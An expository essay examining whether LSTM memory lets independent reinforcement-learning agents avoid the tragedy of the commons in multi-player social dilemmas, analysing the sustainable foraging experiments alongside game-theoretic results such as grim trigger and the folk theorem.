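# Whether recurrent memory alone lets learning agents escape social dilemmas with several players

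## Social dilemmas, learning agents and recurrent memory

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone does. In overfishing, for example, each crew earns more by catching more fish, but the fishery collapses if every crew does so. Biologists, economists and political scientists study such dilemmas in animals and people. Computer scientists study them by placing artificial agents that learn by trial and error in simulated dilemmas and recording the behaviour they learn.

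Such agents often ruin the resource they live on, plausibly because many of them respond only to the present moment. Recurrent memory, an internal state that a neural network carries from one step to the next, gives an agent some record of the past. This could let it detect that the resource is shrinking and connect the decline with earlier harvests. Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) tested this in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* and found that a single agent often learned to live within its resource, while groups of ten usually exhausted theirs. Explaining that gap requires some terms from game theory and machine learning.

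### From two players to many

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard social dilemma for two players, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives each player 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

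Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or taking turns at exploiting each other. Players must also have at least one of two motives for defecting. The first is greed, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with them (4 against 3). The second is fear, where defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating (1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt has only fear, so a player who was certain that the partner would cooperate would cooperate too. Remembering what a partner did is useful first of all for predicting what they will do next. Good prediction can therefore resolve a Stag Hunt, but it doesn't change the best choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the partner does.

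An n-player dilemma extends the conflict to a group, usually of three or more, whose members share one outcome. A simple form is the public goods game, which Murase and Baek (2020) describe in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*. Each of n players has one token and either puts it into a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor ρ (rho), which lies between 1 and n, and then split equally among all n players, including those who put nothing in. If k players contribute, a contributor ends the round with ρk/n, and a defector, who still has the original token, ends with 1 + ρk/n.

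With ten players and ρ = 3, the payoffs look like this:

| Number of contributors (k) | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | – |
| 9 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 |

A player who defects from a fully cooperative group raises its payoff from 3.0 to 3.7. The gain from defecting is 1 − ρ/n, or 0.7, regardless of how many others contribute, because the player saves one token and gives up only the 0.3 it would have got back. Both greed and fear are therefore present, as *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in social dilemmas, defines them for groups. Defecting earns more than contributing when nearly everyone else cooperates (greed) and when hardly anyone does (fear). Larger groups strengthen the incentive to defect if ρ stays the same, since a contributor recovers 0.3 of a token in a group of ten but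 only 0.03 in a group of a hundred.

### Resources that regrow

People contribute to a shared good in a public goods game, whereas in a fishery they take from a shared stock. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how far one person's use reduces what remains for others. It is hard to keep people from using either public goods or common-pool resources, but one person's use leaves less for others only when the good is a common-pool resource. Someone who uses a weather forecast leaves just as much of it for everyone else, whereas a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others.

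When a common-pool resource regrows, past harvests also affect later ones. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, distinguish the stock, the amount present, from the flow that it yields for users to harvest. Because the flow depends on the stock, heavy harvesting now reduces everyone's later harvests.

Suppose, for illustration, that taking one extra fish today reduces a fishery's later regrowth by three fish. A sole owner bears the whole loss and therefore leaves the fish. If ten crews share the fishery equally, each loses 0.3 of a fish, so the crew that takes the extra fish gains 0.7 overall, the same margin as in the ten-player game above. The incentives differ only because the loss is shared, since the fish breed the same way in both cases. Perolat and colleagues point out that even an agent that understood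 the dilemma could not change the outcome by holding back alone.

Their simulations show the same contrast. Agents collected apples, which regrew faster when more apples remained nearby and stopped regrowing for the rest of the episode in any area that agents had stripped bare. A single agent learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. Groups did well at first, while their members still moved at random, but did worse as they learned. At their worst, they gathered fewer than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training. Harvests later recovered, largely because agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps, leaving fewer agents to harvest. All these agents chose actions from their current observation, with no recurrent memory. So the gap between a single agent and a group can appear when neither has recurrent memory, and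 a single agent's success is poor evidence of how a group of such agents will do.

### How the agents learn

These agents use reinforcement learning. At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number that the designer attaches to the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it has observed to what it does, often by way of probabilities. Learning means adjusting the policy so that more reward accumulates over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

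r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 by default. At that value a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight; at 0.9 it would keep less than 0.003%. An agent with the lower discount factor could foresee a collapse 100 steps ahead perfectly well and have almost no reason to prevent it.

Q-learning, a common method in this literature, estimates the discounted reward Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′. A distant loss therefore lowers the estimates for earlier actions only gradually. Until it does, the agent can overvalue an action that slowly ruins a stock.

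An independent learner applies a method of this kind to its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues regard this as a form of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. It also makes learning harder, because the other agents are changing their behaviour at the same time, so the same action in the same situation can bring different results early and late in training. Researchers call this the moving target problem, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning, notes that it grows more pronounced the less the agents know about each other's policies. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), agents that adapt simultaneously in social dilemmas often drift into greedy behaviour and mutual defection unless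 someone modifies their rewards or incentives.

### What a recurrent network carries from step to step

Reinforcement learning is simplest when the current observation contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. When it does not, the environment is partially observable. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of the video game Pong, where a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. Similarly, an agent in a fishery that sees only the current stock of 400 tonnes cannot tell whether the stock has fallen from 500 or risen from 300. If the agent cannot observe the other boats, that trend may be its best clue to how heavily they are fishing.

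An agent could in principle consult its whole history of observations and actions, but the history gets longer with every step. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, describe the more convenient alternative, a recurrent memory function:

mₜ = μ(xₜ, aₜ, mₜ₋₁)

The agent computes its new memory m from the latest observation x, the latest action a and the previous memory. Its policy uses this fixed-size summary, instead of the full record, to choose actions.

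Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the recurrent design that Payne and colleagues later gave their foragers. Each unit of a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two numbers forward: a cell state c, which serves as the longer-term store, and a hidden state h, which goes to the rest of the network. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write the update as

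cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ
hₜ = oₜψ(cₜ)

Here z is new content computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, and ψ is a function that keeps the output within bounds. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state. After 25 steps, 78% of a stored value remains if f stays at 0.99, but only 7% remains if f stays at 0.9.

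An LSTM's gates vary at each step with the input and the previous hidden state, h, and training adjusts the weights that control them. This allows the LSTM to detect a trend. If h still reflects the last stock reading when the next one arrives, the difference between the two can enter the cell state, where a run of declines can accumulate until it changes the agent's action.

Hausknecht and Stone tested such a network by blanking out each frame of Pong with probability one half and feeding the agent one frame at a time. The agent still played well, and individual LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which the agent could detect only by combining frames. They also compared it with an agent that received the last four frames on nine ordinary Atari games, where four frames are enough to make the game fully observable. The LSTM gave no systematic advantage on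 these games.

Storing the past may not require much training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of their networks at its random initial weights, trained the surrounding parts, and still obtained recall over hundreds of steps. Pöppel and colleagues found that LSTMs struggle to revise a stored value when a better one comes along. They also found that LSTMs have limited capacity, which could matter in a large group, where an agent must keep track of many players' actions. But a usable record of the past is still fairly easy to provide. How the agent uses that record depends on the reward that trains the policy, and adding an LSTM does not change that reward.

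### Memory alone, and three questions about it

"Memory alone" here means that agents have a recurrent state, learn independently and maximise only their own reward. They cannot communicate or sign contracts, nobody has altered their rewards to favour cooperation, and no extra component supervises them or picks their strategies. They can still respond to what others do where the environment reveals it. This allows reciprocity, cooperating or defecting according to what others did before. Reciprocity is the main reason to hope that memory alone could produce cooperation in a group, because an agent that answers defection with defection gives the others a selfish reason to cooperate.

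For recurrent memory alone to let learning agents escape a social dilemma, a cooperative strategy that depends on history has to exist, self-interested learners have to reach it, and it has to survive mistakes. Even a very simple strategy can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one example is the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever", which requires a single bit of memory.

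Two players who both follow the rule earn 3 per round. One who breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. For any moderately patient pair, then, a cooperative strategy exists that neither player can gain by abandoning.

Learners can still fail to reach cooperation. If both players currently defect in every round, one who experiments with cooperation gets 0 instead of 1 and learns to stop. In an example from *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025), two simulated agents played a public goods game in an environment that their defections could tip into a degraded state, where both suffered losses until it recovered. With discount factors below 0.7, learning led to full defection from every starting point, and above 0.85 it led to full cooperation.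 In between, both outcomes were stable, and the agents' initial strategies determined which one they reached. There were only two agents, and they responded to the state of the environment and did not reciprocate, so the thresholds should not carry over to larger groups with memory, although the sensitivity to starting points may well do so.

Mistakes also threaten cooperation. Suppose each player intends to cooperate but defects by accident 1% of the time. Under the unforgiving rule, the first accident ends cooperation for good. This happens after about 50 rounds on average with two players, and after about ten in a public goods game with ten players. More forgiving strategies can do better. Murase and Baek constructed one for public goods games with any number of players n, which restores full cooperation after occasional errors if each player remembers the last 2n − 1 rounds. But they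 derived it by reasoning about the game, which doesn't show whether a learning agent would ever find such a strategy.

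## Memory in the sustainable foraging problem: one agent and ten

Most reinforcement learning takes place over many episodes, and the environment resets after each one, so agents can exhaust a simulated fishery many times before they learn to manage it. Because a society that exhausts a real fishery cannot start again, Payne and colleagues asked whether agents could learn sustainable use within a single lifetime. They tested agents first without an LSTM and then with one.

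### The pasture

The sustainable foraging problem has three environments, which differ in how fast the resource replenishes. Agents survive in the forest however much they take, and die in the desert whatever they do. In the pasture they survive only if they limit how much they take, so Payne and colleagues studied only the pasture.

Each agent starts with 100 units of energy, uses 2 per step, and dies if it runs out. In one step it can gather up to 5 units from the shared resource. The agent chooses an energy threshold and gathers only if its energy is below that threshold. The thresholds of 30, 50 and 80 are moderate, because the agent gathers only when it is running low. A threshold of 5,000 is greedy, because an agent can hardly ever store that much and so gathers at almost every step.

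The resource starts at 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% at each step. A group of ten therefore starts with 5,000 units. Each member has as much as a single agent would have alone, so any difference between one agent and ten has to come from how they behave and learn.

The reward at each step is the logarithm of the agent's energy, so more energy always brings more reward, although each extra unit adds less than the one before. An agent needs only 2 units per step to live, but it can keep raising its reward for a long time by hoarding.

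### Two ways of learning

The experiment used two kinds of learner. The first, online neuro-evolution, evolves a population of 30 small networks inside each agent. At each step, the agent picks one network, favouring those with high fitness scores, and updates that network's score with the reward that follows. It then combines two of the fitter networks, alters the result slightly at random, and replaces the least fit network with it.

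The second learner, a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), has a single network and adjusts its weights at every step by Q-learning. Despite the name, the basic version in this experiment has no recurrent memory. Its network has the same layers as those of the neuro-evolution agents.

All the networks receive the resource level, the number of agents alive, the number currently gathering, and the number of agents that chose each threshold in the previous step. These inputs feed a hidden layer of only three units, followed by one output per threshold. To add memory, the researchers replaced the first layer with an LSTM of the same size and gave it the last 25 observations in order.

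So even the agents without an LSTM had access to what the group had chosen one step earlier. The experiment therefore compares agents given one step of the group's history with agents given 25.

### What happened to them

Agents with a fixed strategy behaved as intended. A single agent that always used the threshold of 50 kept the resource healthy for 1,000 steps, while one that was always greedy emptied it and starved.

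Single learning agents without an LSTM mostly learned to be greedy. When they could choose between one greedy and one moderate action, 2% of the neuro-evolution agents and 10% of the DRQN agents survived 1,000 steps. Payne and colleagues call these survivors lucky because they lived by failing to learn the greedy strategy. Many neuro-evolution agents became moderate after the resource crashed. The resource then began to recover, but as it grew, the agents became greedy again and died. Offering agents all four thresholds slowed their learning, but most still died.

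With an LSTM, most single agents survived. The neuro-evolution agents still preferred the greedy action at first, but they mixed it with others and cut back when the resource began to fall quickly. They died in only a few of the 30 runs. DRQN agents did less well. In most runs they also settled on moderate use, but a sizeable share of them stayed too greedy and died.

Groups of ten did much worse. None of the neuro-evolution agents without an LSTM survived. Those with an LSTM made more varied choices early on and took fewer greedy actions as the resource declined, which prolonged their lives but usually didn't save the resource. One of the paper's two versions reports that about two agents in ten were still alive on average when numbers stabilised, while the other reports that LSTM neuro-evolution agents lasted all 3,000 steps in 14% of runs.

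An average of two survivors could mean that two agents lived in every run, or that all ten lived in a fifth of the runs and none in the rest. Only the second would show that whole groups sometimes learn restraint. The 14% figure suggests that long survival was concentrated in a minority of runs. But with 30 runs per condition, 14% is only about four runs, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 30%. The experiment shows that groups with this kind of memory usually fail, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often they succeed.

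### How much greed the pasture can bear

The published parameters make it possible to work out what a group can afford. Suppose that a moderate agent gathers a steady 2 units per step, just enough to live on, that a greedy agent gathers 5, and that nothing caps the growth of the resource. If the stock is S and the total harvest is H, the stock changes at each step by

0.005S − H

Growth can supply 2 units per agent only if the stock holds at least 400 units per agent (2/0.005). Below that level, even steady moderate use drains the stock. The starting stock of 500 units per agent grows by 2.5 units, which leaves a margin of half a unit.

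If every agent is greedy, the stock per agent after t steps is

1,000 − 500 × 1.005ᵗ

It drops below 400 after about 37 steps and reaches zero after about 139. These times are the same for one agent and for ten. What differs is that a group can be partly greedy:

| Greedy members out of ten | Total harvest per step | Steps until stock is below 4,000 | Steps until stock is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
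| 0 | 20 | never | never |
| 1 | 23 | never | never |
| 2 | 26 | 360 | 654 |
| 3 | 29 | 163 | 398 |
| 5 | 35 | 82 | 252 |
| 10 | 50 | 37 | 139 |

At the start, the pasture grows 25 units per step, enough to support one greedy member of the group but not two. If everyone is greedy and one agent turns moderate, the total harvest falls from 50 to 47 units per step, and the pasture runs out about 13 steps later than it otherwise would. The moderate agent has only about 50 units in reserve and starves about 25 steps after that. Its greedy neighbours have stored more than 500 units each and live for about another 280 steps.

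Real agents don't gather at a steady rate, and their energy reserves let the pasture withstand more greedy gathering than the table indicates. An agent that starts with 100 units of energy and a threshold of 50 gathers nothing for the first 25 steps. If eight members do this while two are greedy, the stock grows to about 5,400 units, enough to sustain both greedy members but not a third.

Reserves also let agents switch strategy late. Suppose that all ten agents are greedy and then all switch to the threshold of 50. They can live on stored energy while the resource recovers, and by this calculation they could wait until about step 103, when only some 165 units per agent remain. An LSTM that covers 25 steps should be able to detect the decline well before then, because ten greedy agents remove 13% of the stock in the first 25 steps. The signal is much weaker when only some agents are greedy.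 With two greedy agents and steady use by the rest, the stock falls by about 0.5% over the same period.

Deaths can also save the remaining agents, since two moderate agents need a stock of only 800 units, less than a sixth of what the group started with. The beam in the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues also reduced the number of harvesters, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the resulting sustainability to exclusion, not voluntary restraint. The agents on the pasture could not exclude anyone, but starvation has a similar effect. The survival of a few agents to the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the group learned to cooperate.

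### Does the dilemma explain the gap?

Payne and colleagues attribute the difference in results between one agent and ten to incentives. In their view, an LSTM lets a lone agent balance short-term against long-term reward. In a group, an agent that abandons the sustainable strategy can earn more than those that keep to it, which leads to the tragedy of the commons. They conclude that knowledge of the past is not enough in the n-player game, and propose an explicit reflective layer as the next step.

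Restraint gives a single agent more total reward than greed if its life is long enough. An agent that is always greedy has stored about 517 units when the resource runs out, and it starves near step 397. If a dead agent earns nothing, an agent that is always moderate overtakes the greedy agent's total reward after about 550 steps.

If the agent is in a group with eight moderate members and one greedy one, and it becomes greedy too, then under the steady-use assumption the resource lasts about 650 steps and the agent lives for about 1,680. Staying moderate would overtake becoming greedy only after about 2,900 steps, almost the full length of the 3,000-step runs. The first member to become greedy does even better, because the resource can sustain one greedy member indefinitely.

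Another experiment by Perolat and colleagues, again without recurrent memory, also points to incentives. Only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to guard a territory and generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside it, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. The beam gave this agent something close to private ownership, and it harvested its territory sustainably with the same kind of network as the others.

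But incentives may not explain the whole gap on the pasture. Several other features of the experiment could have made restraint hard to learn in a group, and some of them also make it less clear what memory did for the single agent.

### A reward that favours the short term

The neuro-evolution agents scored a network by the reward immediately after its choice. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that the version without an LSTM had an incentive to maximise immediate reward and could not be expected to find a sustainable strategy. Adding an LSTM changed what the networks could observe but did not change this scoring rule.

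The rule also makes it hard to tell good choices from bad ones. At 100 units of energy, gathering raises the store to 103 and abstaining lowers it to 98, a difference of only 0.05 in the logarithm. An agent with 400 units receives about 1.4 more than one with 100, whatever it does next. A network's score could therefore depend more on when the agent used it than on which actions it selected.

Q-learning can take later rewards into account, but it would need to discount them very little to favor moderation. If a single agent can choose only between permanent greed and permanent moderation, moderation is better when its discount factor is above about 0.997. At 0.99, a common setting, greed is better even without competitors.

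A better memory also would not necessarily help an agent learn about distant consequences. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates remembering from credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. It uses a T-shaped maze in which the agent must choose the correct turn at the end of a long corridor. In one version, the agent sees a clue to the correct turn at the start and only has to remember it. In the other, it must first step away from the corridor to look at the clue, and it doesn't find out until the end whether the detour was worthwhile.

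The study compared LSTMs with Transformers, networks that look back over a stored sequence instead of carrying a summary forward. Transformers solved the first version even when they had to remember the clue for 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the second version, both failed when the detour paid off only after 250 steps. Transformers had remembered for longer than that in the first version, so limited memory did not explain their failure.

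On the pasture, restraint brings benefits only after hundreds of steps. A fair test of memory should therefore vary how heavily the agents discount future rewards, and include settings in which a single agent clearly gains by conserving the resource. Otherwise, a failure in a group of ten might only show that the agents discounted the future too heavily.

### Did the single agent use its memory?

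The single agent's success is the main evidence that the LSTM gave agents an awareness of time. But an agent can survive on the pasture without memory by always choosing the threshold of 50. Random choices can also work if the agent is greedy on fewer than half of its steps and otherwise abstains because its energy is above the threshold. It then gathers less than 2.5 units per step on average, which is less than the starting stock regrows.

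This matters because LSTM agents made more mixed choices than the others. An LSTM also has many more parameters to learn. With seven inputs and three units, it has 132, compared with 24 for an ordinary layer. Some of the LSTM agents may have survived because they were slower to learn greedy behavior, like the lucky agents without memory.

Payne and colleagues observed LSTM agents taking fewer greedy actions as the resource fell, which slow learning alone would not produce. But every network received the current resource level as input, so an agent could respond to a low level without remembering that it used to be higher.

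Researchers could help settle this with a control that keeps the LSTM but gives it either the current observation 25 times or the last 25 observations in shuffled order. The network would have the same number of weights to learn, but the trend would be missing or scrambled. If single agents still survived as often, memory of the decline could not be the reason they survive.

The groups may have failed because their networks were too small. Payne and colleagues used only three hidden units, while Perolat and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. Three units might be enough to follow one falling stock but too few to follow the changing choices of a group. Testing larger networks with and without memory would show whether size was the problem.

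### One lifetime to learn in

Learning within a single lifetime is central to Payne and colleagues' question, but it makes their experiment a severe test of memory. An agent has to discover how the resource behaves while using it up, and a group may deplete the resource beyond recovery before its members have learned anything useful.

Earlier work on the same problem, by two of the three researchers, used neuro-evolution over repeated episodes. After a few early deaths, a single agent without an LSTM began foraging in moderation and continued to do so, but groups still failed to sustain the resource. Repetition therefore had a similar effect on the single agent to that of the LSTM in the later experiment, and the benefit did not carry over to groups in either case. This makes incentives a more plausible explanation of the group result and weakens the case that the single agent needed memory.

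Much longer adaptation can lead to restraint in larger populations, though not reliably. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated thousands of agents with LSTMs for a million steps without ever resetting the world. The agents received no reward. They reproduced if they kept their energy high enough for long enough, and passed on slightly altered copies of their networks. Some stayed beside patches of food and ate sparingly while the food spread. But populations collapsed in three of the five runs, and the researchers analysed one of the surviving runs in detail.

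They then tested 50 agents from the end of that run, each alone, with different amounts of food. Nine were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. In another test, the agents could reproduce, so competitors appeared after 20 steps. Consumption rose at first, but later the group slowed down again and its members spread out beside the food without eating it.

These agents had far more time to adapt than those on the pasture, but the two settings differed in many other ways. Offspring appeared next to their parents, so an agent that left food uneaten may often have been leaving it for its relatives. Hamon and colleagues name this as a possible cause of the restraint and leave the LSTM's contribution to future work. To find out what memory adds when agents have longer to learn, researchers would have to run the same population with and without the LSTM.

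### A faint signal and an anonymous crowd

A single agent that turns greedy takes an extra 3 units per step, or 0.6% of the starting stock. In a group of ten, the same 3 units are only 0.06% of the starting stock, and the other nine agents are changing their behaviour at the same time. This makes it much harder for an agent to learn how its own greed affects the resource. Ten agents that cared only about the group's total reward might fail for the same reason, even though they would face no social dilemma.

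Researchers could check this by giving every agent the group's average reward and changing nothing else. If LSTM groups then managed the pasture well, selfish incentives would be the likely cause of their earlier failure. If they still exhausted it, the failure would be at least partly due to the difficulty of learning in a group.

*Kant-Q* (2026) describes a related change in a simulated fishery, where the remaining fish double each month up to 20 tons per agent. The Kant-Q algorithm learns one action for all agents to take together, based only on the current stock. Every agent caught 120 tons over twelve months, or 10 tons a month, without overusing the lake. The result illustrates how a group can succeed without memory when its members cannot act separately, because nobody can take more while the others hold back. The fishery is also easier to manage than the pasture because it regrows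 far faster.

The agents' limited observations also restrict how much memory could help them. On the pasture they see how many others chose each threshold, but not which ones. An LSTM can record that two agents were greedy in each of the last 25 steps, but it cannot tell whether they were the same two each time. Even if it could, the agent could not use that knowledge, because it cannot withhold anything from a particular neighbour. If it responds to greed by being greedy itself, it also takes from the moderate agents and brings the collapse closer.

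A fair test of memory in groups would compare agents given only anonymous totals with agents given records of what each agent did. It would also vary whether agents can direct a response at a particular individual. An agent with neither individual records nor targeted responses can at most make its own restraint depend on how many others are restrained.

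## What cooperation through history requires as groups grow

In theory, a group of any size can sustain cooperation even if its members know only how many others cooperate. The proof uses the rule from the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, called grim trigger, under which each member cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever.

### The threat of ending cooperation

Suppose that all n players in a repeated public goods game follow grim trigger. Each earns ρ per round. A player who defects gets 1 + ρ(n − 1)/n in that round and, because everyone then defects, 1 in every later round. Following the rule is at least as good as breaking it when

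ρ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1 + ρ(n − 1)/n + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to

γ ≥ (n − ρ)/(ρ(n − 1))

If ρ is 1.5, two players need a discount factor of at least 0.33, ten need 0.63 and a hundred need 0.66. As the group grows, the threshold approaches 1/ρ, or 0.67, but never exceeds it. This is because a defector gains at most the one token it keeps, and loses ρ − 1 per round once cooperation ends, regardless of group size.

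Grim trigger also needs little memory. A player can follow it by contributing only if all n players contributed in the previous round, which requires one round of history and no record of who did what.

These thresholds look low next to the 0.997 that a single agent needed on the pasture to prefer permanent moderation to permanent greed, largely because punishment in this game begins one round after the offence. If the group took L rounds to notice, a player could defect L times before anyone responded, and γ^L would replace γ in the condition. For ten players and ρ = 1.5, a delay of 25 rounds raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.98, and 100 rounds raises it to 0.995. A longer memory helps with this only if it lets agents detect defection sooner.

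### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Grim trigger illustrates a family of results that game theorists call the folk theorem. As Szabó and Fáth (2007) explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, some of these results were common knowledge in the 1950s but unpublished. Friedman in 1971 and Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986 later proved general versions. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, any achievable set of payoffs that gives everyone more than mutual defection can arise in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

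Full cooperation is only one of these equilibria. Suppose that nine of ten players contribute in every round and the tenth never does. With ρ = 1.5, each contributor gets 1.35, which is more than the 1 each would get if everyone defected. If the nine threaten to stop for good as soon as one of them quits, none of them gains by quitting when γ is at least 0.71. With γ above about 0.94, the same threat can keep seven players contributing while three never do. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect forever, at any discount factor.

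The folk theorem shows that patient, self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will, and it does not explain how they might learn the strategies required. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) raise the same issue for evolution, where it matters how often a strategy arises by mutation, how often it takes over a population and how long it lasts. Experiments are needed to show whether independent learners find such strategies.

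The theorem is also of little help with group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, point out that the standard analysis fixes the number of players and then lets the discount factor approach 1. Players who are patient by ordinary standards may not be patient enough for a very large group, and this becomes a serious problem once they make mistakes.

### Mistakes become more frequent and threats become weaker

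If each player defects by accident with probability e, everyone contributes in a given round with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Under grim trigger, cooperation therefore lasts 1/(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ) rounds on average. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 50 rounds for two players, about ten for ten players, and fewer than two for a hundred.

Mistakes also weaken the threat itself, because a defector has less to lose if cooperation will soon end anyway. Suppose that players who intend to defect also contribute by accident with probability e. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium only if

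1 − ρ/n ≤ γ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − 2e)(ρ − 1)/(1 − γ(1 − e)ⁿ)

The left side is what a player gains by defecting now. The right side is the future cooperation that the player puts at risk, allowing for the chance that someone else would have ended it in the same round. With ρ = 1.5, a 1% error rate raises the discount factor needed for ten players from 0.63 to 0.70. At that error rate, no discount factor is high enough in a group of more than 41.

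Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a much more general result. In one of their examples, players learn after each round only whether anyone defected. If nobody makes mistakes, this single bit can support cooperation in a group of any size, and larger groups need no more patience. If every player makes mistakes at some fixed rate, the signal no longer supports cooperation in large groups, because somebody almost always defects by accident and one more defection hardly ever changes the signal. For a given discount factor, the information players need grows in proportion to group size.

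Aggregate signals rarely provide that much. Recording the number of defectors among 1,000 players takes about 10 bits, while recording whether each player defected takes 1,000 bits. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the level of exploitation of a common-pool resource as a typical aggregate signal. If an agent sees only that a shared stock is declining, remembering the decline more accurately doesn't reveal who caused it.

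Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. When the signals players receive barely depend on any one person's action, players have to act almost as if each round were the only one, which means defecting in a public goods game. An example in *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) covers the limiting case, where the population is so large that it doesn't react to a single free rider.

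### Punishing one member of a group

In a pair, a player can punish a defector by withholding cooperation from that partner. In a public goods game, withholding a token lowers every other member's payoff by ρ/n. If one of ten players defects and another withholds a token in response, the original defector loses 0.15, but so does each of the eight players who did not defect. The punisher also keeps a token, as any defector does.

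In a group of more than two, it can be hard to tell why another player defected. Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, consider a form of tit-for-tat that works well in pairs. Each player copies the partner's last move but can also correct their own mistakes. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Charlie all use this strategy and Alice defects by accident. Bob and Charlie defect in response, and Alice tries to make amends by contributing. But Bob and Charlie now see each other defecting. Neither can tell whether the other is punishing Alice or attacking the group, so both keep defecting to protect themselves.

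One way to avoid the problem is to ignore who did what and have everyone stop together. Under the all-or-none strategy, a player contributes only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone contributed or nobody did. After a mistake, the whole group defects for k rounds and then resumes cooperation. If players are very patient and mistakes are rare, defecting doesn't pay when

k(ρ − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ/n

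With ρ = 1.5, two rounds of memory are enough for a group of any size to recover from mistakes, so large groups don't always need a long memory.

The all-or-none strategy works well only if mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 1%, two rounds of punishment barely deter defection in a group of ten. With three rounds, a group of ten in which everyone follows the rule attempts full cooperation in about 74% of rounds. A group of a hundred would attempt it in only 5% and spend the rest punishing accidents. Murase and Baek also object that an all-or-none player earns less than a co-player who always defects, because the defector profits each time the others start contributing again.

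Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment is a poor basis for cooperation in large groups generally. If players make mistakes and everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, cooperation is impossible unless 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many rounds ahead players care about, grows almost exponentially with group size. Sanctions aimed at individuals require far less patience. Their example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors members' sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, so it doesn't have to threaten everyone with a price war.

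### Why error correction can require a longer memory

Murase and Baek wanted a strategy that would restore cooperation after mistakes without leaving its user open to exploitation. They set three requirements:

- **Efficiency:** if everyone uses the strategy, the group cooperates in almost every round as mistakes become very rare.
- **Defensibility:** no co-player can earn more than the strategy's user in the long run, even if all the co-players conspire.
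- **Distinguishability:** the user earns more than co-players who always contribute. In an evolving population, this helps to stop unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance and attracting defectors.

Efficiency and defensibility together make universal use of the strategy an equilibrium. Suppose that one player switches to something else and earns x per round, while each of the others earns y. Defensibility means that x ≤ y. The group as a whole can never earn more than nρ per round, so

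nx ≤ (n − 1)y + x ≤ nρ

and therefore x ≤ ρ. The player would have earned ρ by not switching, so switching brings no gain. This holds for any ρ between 1 and n, but it assumes that players don't discount the future and that mistakes are vanishingly rare.

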